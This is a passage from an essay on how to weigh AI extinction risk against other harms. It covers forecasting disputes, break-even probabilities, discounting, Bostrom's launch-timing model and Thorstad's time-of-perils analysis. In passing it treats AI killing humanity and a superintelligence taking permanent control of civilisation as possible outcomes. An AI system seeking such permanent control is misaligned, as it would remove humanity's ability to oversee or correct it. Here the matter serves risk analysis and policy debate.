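In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore all these figures, high and low. A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing so far has been much like extinction by AI. A forecaster could also derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. No comparable theory exists for the development and control of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

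The tournament supports their complaint. Even after months of trying to persuade each other, an AI specialist at the 75th percentile gave 12%, while a superforecaster at the 25th percentile gave a figure at least a hundred times lower. Data on present-day harm wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but people who worry about extinction are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

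A good track record on other questions is only limited evidence that a forecaster estimates tiny probabilities accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who knows it too but never answers below 1%. The rival overstates a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000, but loses hardly any points for this because such events almost never happen. Telling the two apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure. So superforecasters could predict elections and wars well and still enormously overestimate the probability of extinction.

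Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the risk are more likely to be too high than too low, because people who fear AI are drawn to AI safety and to forecasting. They also reply to the model-error argument that if a forecaster must allow for flaws in every model, the final number can't come from a model and has to be a guess. This seems right. It shows that the allowance for error is a judgement, but not that making no allowance would be any better.

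*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities for rare and unprecedented events. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reason it gives is that numbers make it possible to hold people to account for their predictions about AI. This works well for predictions about next year's systems but hardly at all for predictions about extinction.

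*Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the better reply, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to go ahead. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and whoever makes it acts on some view of the risk, whether or not they write it down.

A commenter on the essay makes a related point. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger. The commenter asks how they can be so confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and why they don't also require policies that would help if the risk is high. They would presumably answer, as they do in a note, that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden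 of proof. This is a reasonable principle about legitimate government, but it gives a charity deciding where to send its own money no reason to set $p$ at zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may be useful to private decision-makers.

Another comment raises a problem with low estimates. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth and were certain to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but calling off the deflection would be a terrible mistake. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AI extinction a probability of 0.38% may be assuming that companies and governments will do a lot of successful safety work. If so, the low figure depends on that work and isn't a reason to cancel it.

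### Which estimates are tiny?

On the Earth-only estimate of the future, where extinction costs $10^{16}$ lives, the break-even probability against fraud was 1 in 10 billion. Every estimate below exceeds it:

| Estimate | Probability | Multiple of the break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, extinction within a decade | over 10% | over 1 billion |
| AI specialists in the tournament, median, by 2100 | 3% | 300 million |
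| Superforecasters, median, by 2100 | 0.38% | 38 million |
| LeCun's upper limit | 0.01% | 1 million |
| The public's median when answering in odds, all causes, by 2100 | 1 in 15 million | about 670 |

Extinction would be such a large loss that it would still rank first even if the superforecasters had overestimated its probability by a factor of a million. Unreliable forecasts are therefore less of a problem for the ranking than for policy. But hardly any evidence about probability could overturn such a ranking, which reminds Narayanan and Kapoor of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

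The comparison to Pascal's mugging is fair for someone who accepts the bottom row, or who thinks LeCun's real figure is far below his upper limit. Such a person can put extinction first only by letting a very small probability decide the ranking, and philosophers disagree about whether a ranking may ignore such probabilities. The comparison is unfair to someone who accepts 0.38% or more. People insure their houses and change their diets over risks of that size, and nobody calls those decisions Pascal's muggings. Even 0.01% is about 30 times a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning.

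The probability that a single donor's gift will prevent extinction is tiny, though. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that a billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If the risk is 10%, the billion lowers it by 1 in 1,000, and a gift of $100 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. A donor who ignores chances that small has no reason to give, but few people would call the reduction negligible if a government spent the whole billion. That donor would also have to refuse to help prevent the cyberattack in the running example, because $100 is very unlikely to make the difference there either.

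## Does extinction still rank first if only people alive today count?

With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, any probability of extinction above 1 in 10 billion put hazard X ahead of fraud. If a life that never begins is no loss, only the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people now alive remain, and the break-even probability against F becomes

$$b = \frac{10^{6}}{8 \times 10^{9}} = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

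or 0.0125%. This is more than a million times higher than before but still below most published estimates. The table shows how it changes with the size of F:

| Certain loss from F (life-equivalents) | Break-even probability | Superforecasters' median (0.38%) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 304 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 30 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 800 | 3 |

Forecasts now affect the order. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% puts fraud narrowly ahead of extinction in the middle row. The public's answer of 1 in 15 million gives an expected loss of about 530 lives, which puts extinction last in every row.

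The ranking also depends on the period counted. The superforecasters estimated the risk up to 2100. If fraud causes a loss of a million life-equivalents every year, the total by then will be about 74 million, and the break-even probability rises to 0.9%. Fraud then outranks extinction on the superforecasters' median estimate, but not on the AI specialists' 3%. Both losses shrink if we strictly count only people alive today, because few of them will still be alive in 2090.

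If only people alive today count, extinction is also only slightly worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. In Parfit's example, going from killing 99% of people to killing everyone adds only 80 million deaths. A 2% chance that an AI-designed virus kills half of humanity has an expected loss of 80 million lives, the same as a 1% chance of extinction.

### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the average American's risk of dying in one of these over the next decade at about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

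Their calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, one statistical life is worth $7 million. The steps are:

1. A package of precautions costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
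2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

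The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost on cautious assumptions. With the figures Shulman and Thornley think more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The reduction in risk is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would pay for itself in benefits to living Americans if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 50,000.

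The economist Charles Jones looks at AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what a person who cares only about their own life would give up to make extinction less likely. The best share of income to spend, $s$, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability of extinction, $\eta$ is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, $v$ is about 180. With $\eta$ at 0.01 and $\delta$ at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so spending should be nearly 2% of income.

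In Jones's full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

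In a third of the simulations, the optimal spending was zero, either because the risk was very low or because money did little to reduce it. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other inputs stay at their baseline. Jones's argument is therefore much more sensitive to forecasts than Bostrom's.

A project can pass a cost-benefit test and still not be the best use of money. Shulman and Thornley's package would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each on their cautious figures, while bednets save a life for about $4,000. AI safety may save lives for less. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If so, and if only the 8 billion people alive today count, AI safety costs $12,500 per life saved when the risk is 0.1%, which is more than bednets cost, and $125 when the risk is 10%, which is far less.

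On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion spent on safety removes only about 0.001% of the extinction risk, roughly a thousand times less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. At that rate, bednets would do more good per dollar even if the risk were 10%. Nobody has good data on which assumption is closer to the truth, so a donor who counts only present lives has at least as much reason to study how well safety work reduces the risk as to refine estimates of how likely extinction is.

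### Between zero and full weight

Person-affecting views give a reason not to count people who may never exist. On these views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A child who dies of malaria loses a future, but failing to conceive a child who would have been happy harms no one, because that child never exists to suffer the loss.

Some versions of this view count only people alive now, while others also count everyone who will exist whatever we do. The wider version makes fraud weigh more against extinction, because it counts future fraud losses in full, including those of someone born in 2040 and defrauded in 2070. If humanity dies out in 2035, that person never exists and so adds nothing to the loss from extinction.

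In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, defenders of these views deny that they are selfish and see nothing obviously altruistic about creating happy people while existing people suffer. A critic there objects that, on this view, extinction doesn't matter as long as everyone alive lives out their days happily. This is a serious objection, since many people would think something had gone badly wrong if the last generation died contentedly and left nobody behind.

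Part of that reaction can count even on a person-affecting view, because living people want humanity to continue. Shulman and Thornley propose measuring this desire by what citizens would pay. If each American would contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which would save few people in a catastrophe but could let the survivors rebuild.

Even slight concern for future people is enough to change the ranking. If each of Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives counts for a thousandth of a present life, together they count for $10^{13}$ present lives, and the break-even probability against F falls from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 10 million. Jones adds only one future generation, the same size as the present one, and his baseline spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

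Discounting keeps the total small. Suppose the population stays at 8 billion and everyone lives for 80 years, so that 100 million people are born each year. At a discount rate of $r$ a year, all future births together are worth

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{r}$$

present lives, even if humanity lasts for ever. The table adds the 8 billion people already alive, whose deaths count in full:

| Discount rate | Future lives, in present lives | Total loss from extinction | Break-even probability against F |
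|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 108 billion | 1 in 108,000 |
| 1% | 10 billion | 18 billion | 1 in 18,000 |
| 3% | 3.3 billion | 11.3 billion | 1 in 11,300 |
| 7% | 1.4 billion | 9.4 billion | 1 in 9,400 |

The earlier break-even of 1 in 1,000 at a 1% discount rate assumed a population of only a billion and also discounted the lives of people alive today. At a rate of 3% or more, all future people together count for less than half as much as the present population, so discounting at these rates gives nearly the same ranking as ignoring future people.

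US agencies use discount rates of 2%, 3% and 7% a year, partly because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere. That is a reason to discount money, but it doesn't show that a later death matters less. At 3% a year, one death today counts for as much as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now, which is hard to defend as a judgement about how much those deaths matter.

### When delay costs lives

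Some ways of preventing extinction involve slowing AI down. When future lives dominate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point can justify Bostrom's delay of 10 million years. If only people alive today count, and advanced AI would have prevented every death during the delay, the same cut justifies only about 15 months. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a one-point cut saves 80 million existing people on average.

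*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* judges delays to AI by their effects on people alive today. It accepts a one-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points but rejects a ten-year delay that lowers it by one point. It argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that AI systems that killed humanity might go on to build a civilisation of their own. Neither argument assumes that future people are worthless.

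Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed calculation of this kind, setting aside future generations for the purpose. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left and that superintelligence, if it went well, would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, increases life expectancy if the probability $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

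$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which means any risk below about 97%. Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. In his simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

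$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the answer is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait a little over nine years. Starting from 10%, they should launch at once.

Those results depend on a simplification that overstates how many people would die during a wait. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant annual death rate of 2.5%, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With today's actual death rate of about 0.8%, the launch point in the same example falls from 19% to about 6%. It would rise again during a long wait, as the present population aged.

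Bostrom's more elaborate models include discounting, risk aversion and changes in the pace of safety research. In these models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, when researchers could test the actual system. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could backfire.

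The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this disclaimer doesn't fully excuse Bostrom, who chose to publish this analysis and leave the one that includes future generations for later. Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't address consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Jan Kulveit argues on LessWrong that living people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

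Bostrom concedes in his LessWrong replies that people have such preferences. He adds that he would endorse the person-affecting stance only as one component of a more complex view, and that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future ones. He is probably right about governments, but caring much less about future people is very different from not caring at all. If each future life counts for a thousandth of a present one, a one-point cut in the risk is worth about 1,600 years of delay instead of 15 months.

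Other critics on LessWrong object that the model compares only ordinary life, very long life and death. A few people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, and including that possibility would strengthen the case for waiting. Another critic points out that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does write that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it.

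## How large is the expected future once later risks are counted?

Bostrom's lowest estimate of the future, $10^{16}$ lives, assumes that people will live on Earth for another billion years. Preventing extinction this century does not secure that time, because humanity must still survive about ten million more centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that these later risks can enormously shrink the value of preventing extinction, especially for people who think extinction is likely. He grants that future lives count in full and that expected value is the right way to rank options, and disputes only how long humanity can expect to last.

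### A constant risk in every century

Thorstad starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, $v$, and every century carries the same probability of extinction, $r$. This $r$ is a period risk, the probability of extinction within one period, as opposed to the total risk over all time. Humanity survives the present century with probability $1-r$, the present century and the next with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

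$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that an action removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by $f \times r$. Survival is worth $v$ for the present century plus $v(1-r)/r$ for the later ones, which adds up to $v/r$. The value of the action is

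$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

In the running example, $v/r$ takes the place of $L$, the loss from extinction. If ten billion people live through each century, $v$ is 10 billion life-equivalents. With $r$ at 20%, $L$ is 50 billion, and the break-even probability against fraud is

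$$b = \frac{10^{6}}{5 \times 10^{10}} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

Bostrom's estimate gave 1 in 10 billion, and counting only people alive today gave 1 in 8,000. So at this level of risk, extinction is only about six times as bad when we count the whole future as when we count just the people alive today.

Under the Simple Model, extinction loses its astronomical lead but still comes first on most forecasts. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives an expected loss of 190 million life-equivalents, 190 times the loss from fraud. More generally, the probability of extinction from AI is part of $r$, so the expected loss from hazard X is AI's share of this century's total extinction risk multiplied by 10 billion. X outranks fraud as long as that share is more than 1 in 10,000.

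The model matters more for someone deciding where to give money. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk from AI. That would save 500,000 lives on average, counting future ones, at $2,000 each, which is half the price of saving a life with bednets. On Jones's baseline assumptions, each life would cost $2 million.

### Why high risk lowers the stakes

People who want more work on extinction usually argue that the risk is high, but in the Simple Model a high risk weakens their case. If the risk stays high, the people saved from one catastrophe will probably soon die in another. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $0.01 \times v/r$, which is a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and five centuries when it is 0.2%.

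But the $r$ in $v/r$ is the risk in *later* centuries. Someone can think the present century is extremely dangerous and still expect a vast future if they expect the danger to pass. Thorstad's argument therefore applies only to people who think the risk is high and will remain so.

The model also assumes that every century is worth the same, although later centuries might hold more people or better lives. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, and removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk is worth $fv/r$. Under quadratic growth, the tenth century is worth a hundred times the present one, and the same action is worth $fv(2-r)/r^2$. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, adds cubic growth, which might occur if humanity settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's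 risk is worth, in present centuries:

| Risk per century | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |
| 0.02% | 500 | 5 million | 75 billion |

Growth can make the stakes astronomical, but mostly for people who already think the risk is low. If the risk is 20%, humanity is unlikely to last long enough to benefit much from growth. Cubic growth would also have to begin soon, but demographers expect the population to shrink.

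Lowering the risk in every century doesn't help much either. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries.

### Total risk and period risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied this reasoning to two well-known calculations. One is Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by $10^{-8}$ would be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplied the reduction by the full $10^{16}$ lives, which is correct only if it applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. With a period risk of $r$, the total risk over $n$ centuries is

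$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

At 20% a century, humanity has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting even 100 centuries, and practically no chance of lasting ten million. For that chance to reach $10^{-8}$, the period risk must satisfy

$$(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-8}$$

Thorstad calculates that the risk would have to be about 1.6 in a million per century, though the equation gives about 1.8 in a million. With either figure, a reduction that sounds tiny requires the risk to fall from 20% by a factor of about 100,000 and stay there.

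No single generation can bring that about. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per century and one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied that Bostrom's action only has to get humanity through the present danger, and that risk can fall later for other reasons. Ord suggests that a 1 in a million chance of that later fall would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and he thinks the real chance is much higher. He points out that the nautilus, a shelled sea animal, has survived for 500 million years, so a risk of around one in a billion per year is possible.

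Ord is right about what the action has to do, but a chance of 1 in a million is too small for the argument to work with Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of $10^{16}$ lives. It gives an expected $10^{10}$ lives, about one century's worth of people. A 1% chance gives $10^{14}$ lives and a break-even probability of 1 in 100 million, so the argument works only with a chance of roughly 1% or a much larger future in space. The nautilus is also an imperfect precedent because humans, unlike the nautilus, can invent things that could wipe them out.

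### Background risk

Thorstad also criticizes a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it would cost to protect humanity from biological catastrophe. They assumed that $250 billion would lower the risk by 1% and that extinction would destroy $10^{16}$ years of life (ten billion people for a million years). The spending looked worthwhile under all three models of the risk they used.

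Thorstad makes two changes. He first adds background risk, meaning the risk of extinction from other causes, so that people saved from a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. He then assumes that the money reduces biological risk only in this century instead of for a million years. The table uses each model's highest estimate of the biological risk and a total risk of 20% per century:

| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With background risk | With background risk and effects in this century only |
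|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| About 1 in 7,000 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 1 in 12,500 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity costs less than that per year of life saved in every row of the original calculation, but in no row after both changes.

Limiting the effects to this century is hard to dispute, since one spending programme is unlikely to keep diseases in check for a million years. The 20% background risk is much more questionable. Ord defends the original assumption that humanity will last about as long as a typical species, and finds it more contentious to assume the risk will stay high. He adds that a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

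Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay near ten billion. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then be born, even if humanity never faced a risk of extinction. Adding the 8 billion people alive now makes $L$ at most 38 billion, with a break-even probability of about 1 in 38,000. Ord answers that including scenarios of permanent population decline would hardly change the average. That is true if larger futures are reasonably probable, because they dominate the average, but it makes how probable they are even more important.

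### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best reply for people who believe current risk is high is the time of perils hypothesis, often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power. The risk is high now, but it will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the dangerous period.

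Suppose the danger lasts for $N$ centuries, counting this one, with a risk of $r$ in each, and that the risk then falls to $r_l$. An action that removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by $fr$. Humanity must then get through the other $N-1$ dangerous centuries, which it does with probability $(1-r)^{N-1}$. The safe future beyond them is worth $v(1-r_l)/r_l$, by the same sum as in the Simple Model. The action's effect on that future is therefore worth

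$$f r\,(1-r)^{N-1} \times \frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The action also makes the dangerous centuries themselves more likely to happen, but this adds less than $fv$.

With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. In the Simple Model it was worth a tenth of a century. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160 centuries. The following table gives the break-even probability of extinction against fraud, with $v$ at 10 billion and a 20% risk in each dangerous century:

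| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 810,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 52,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 230,000 |

The time of perils hypothesis restores something close to Bostrom's break-even probability only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. *High risk, low reward* illustrates the first condition with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

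### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord expects it to develop virtues such as patience and unity, much as a person does while growing up. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the argument, which needs the risk to fall by a factor of thousands. Unity would help, because a country that pays for safety gets only part of the benefit. But uniting everyone would multiply a country's stake in human survival by just 20 even if it had only 5% of the world's population, and by less than seven for China or India, which have over 15% each.

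Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that Thorstad considers among the best. As people become richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of a safety sector. If society divides its resources optimally between the two sectors, risk can rise for some centuries and then fall towards zero.

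Thorstad objects that the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Societies also rarely divide their resources in the best way. Most of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to other countries and later generations, so each government has a reason to spend too little on it.

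Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Colonies many light-years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia, and by then a 20% risk per century would almost certainly have driven humanity extinct.

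These objections make it hard to be confident that the risk will fall, but they leave room for a modest chance that it will, which is all an expected-value calculation requires. The essay *x risk agnosticism* accepts that constant high risk is possible but argues that people should also give some credence to a time of perils. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. Their $L$ is about 850 billion, and 94% of it comes from the 1% scenario. The break-even probability falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 850,000.

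Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in 2022. He may well be right, but to defeat the argument he would have to show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely. There is some reason to think it unlikely, because it requires the risk to fall very far and never rise again. If one century in every hundred brought back a 20% risk, humanity would last only about 500 centuries on average, even if the other 99 carried no risk. Present dangers come largely from recent inventions, and there is no obvious reason to think people will stop inventing.

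### Would advanced AI bring the risk down?

*High risk, low reward* leaves AI aside, though it acknowledges in a note that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission for a ranking of AI hazards, since AI may be both the main danger and the most plausible way out of it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that constant risk is the wrong model for AI. Nuclear war can happen in any year while the weapons exist, so the cumulative risk grows over time. The arrival of superintelligence may be more like a single dangerous period, and if humanity survives it, that danger might not return.

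Surviving a one-time risk from AI would not produce anything like Bostrom's future unless AI also suppressed the other risks. Suppose AI accounts for 15 percentage points of a 20% risk this century and for none afterwards. The other risks remain at 5% a century, so surviving this century is worth 20 centuries of human life instead of five. The break-even probability falls only to 1 in 200,000.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benevolent superintelligence with a permanent advantage over every rival could secure humanity's long-term survival. It puts the chance that this or something else will do so at 5 or 10%, which its author describes in a comment as a subjective judgement. The figure doesn't seem unreasonable, but any system powerful enough to prevent every future catastrophe could also make a tyranny permanent. Advanced AI might also speed up the invention of new weapons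 without giving anyone enough control to contain them. The argument therefore depends on AI turning out well, not just on humanity surviving its arrival.

### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether our predictable effects on the far future can be large enough to outweigh benefits today. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

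To estimate that slight rise, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he assumes it has two trillionths of the effect, which raises the probability of survival by $2 \times 10^{-14}$. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic and chooses it to give the sceptic every advantage.

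The money's effect lasts until a later event makes it irrelevant. That event could be another catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the money saved, or the arrival of a new civilisation, from Earth or elsewhere, that would have replaced humanity anyway. Tarsney treats the yearly rate of such events as constant after the first thousand years and gives results for a wide range of rates.

In his steady state model, humanity stays on Earth for up to 500 million years and produces the equivalent of six billion years of healthy life annually. In his cubic growth model, it starts settling space after a thousand years, moving outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The table gives the value of the existential risk work as a multiple of the value of public health:

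| Yearly rate of events that end the effect | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

If humanity settles space, work on existential risk has a higher expected value than public health work when the rate of later risk is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% a century. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below 0.000000012 a year, about 1 in 80 million. Tarsney considers the first threshold plausible and the second extremely demanding. Even with no later risk, existential risk work would be only six times as valuable as public health work if humanity stayed on Earth.

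These thresholds depend heavily on Thorstad's pessimistic inputs. If $1 million lowered the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the future solar system held a hundred times as much value as the Earth does today, the Earth-only threshold would rise to 0.6% a year. Thorstad also considers an assumption that lowers the threshold in the space model. If each new colony takes a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, expansion slows to half a percent of the speed of light, and the threshold falls to about 0.15% a century.

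Tarsney thinks choosing one set of figures is a mistake, because nobody knows which is right. He proposes giving at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to the settlement of space and, if that happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a later risk of no more than one in a million a year. Even a one in a million chance of both is enough to make the existential risk work 47 times as valuable as public health work. Adding small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of simulated minds makes it 160 billion times as valuable.

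The case for the far future still holds if expected value is the right guide, but on some views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities. In the 47-fold example, the probability that the million dollars makes a difference and the favourable assumptions both hold is $2 \times 10^{-20}$, or 1 in 50 billion billion. Tarsney worries that relying on such small chances is fanatical. He adds that someone more optimistic about safety work and space settlement could reach the same conclusion while relying on probabilities of around 1 in 100 million.

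That result is small largely because it measures what a single donor can achieve, which doesn't affect a ranking of hazards by size. If AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, and humanity would otherwise have a 1% chance of a long and safe future, the chance that AI destroys such a future is about 1 in 26,000.

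## Can hazards that leave humanity alive carry the same stakes?

Humanity could survive for a billion years but make poor use of most of them. If AI helped one government take permanent control of the world, the future might still contain as many lives as Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of $10^{16}$, but much worse ones. Under maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, such a future matters only if it is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) that this rule leaves out too much, even for someone who accepts the astronomical stakes.

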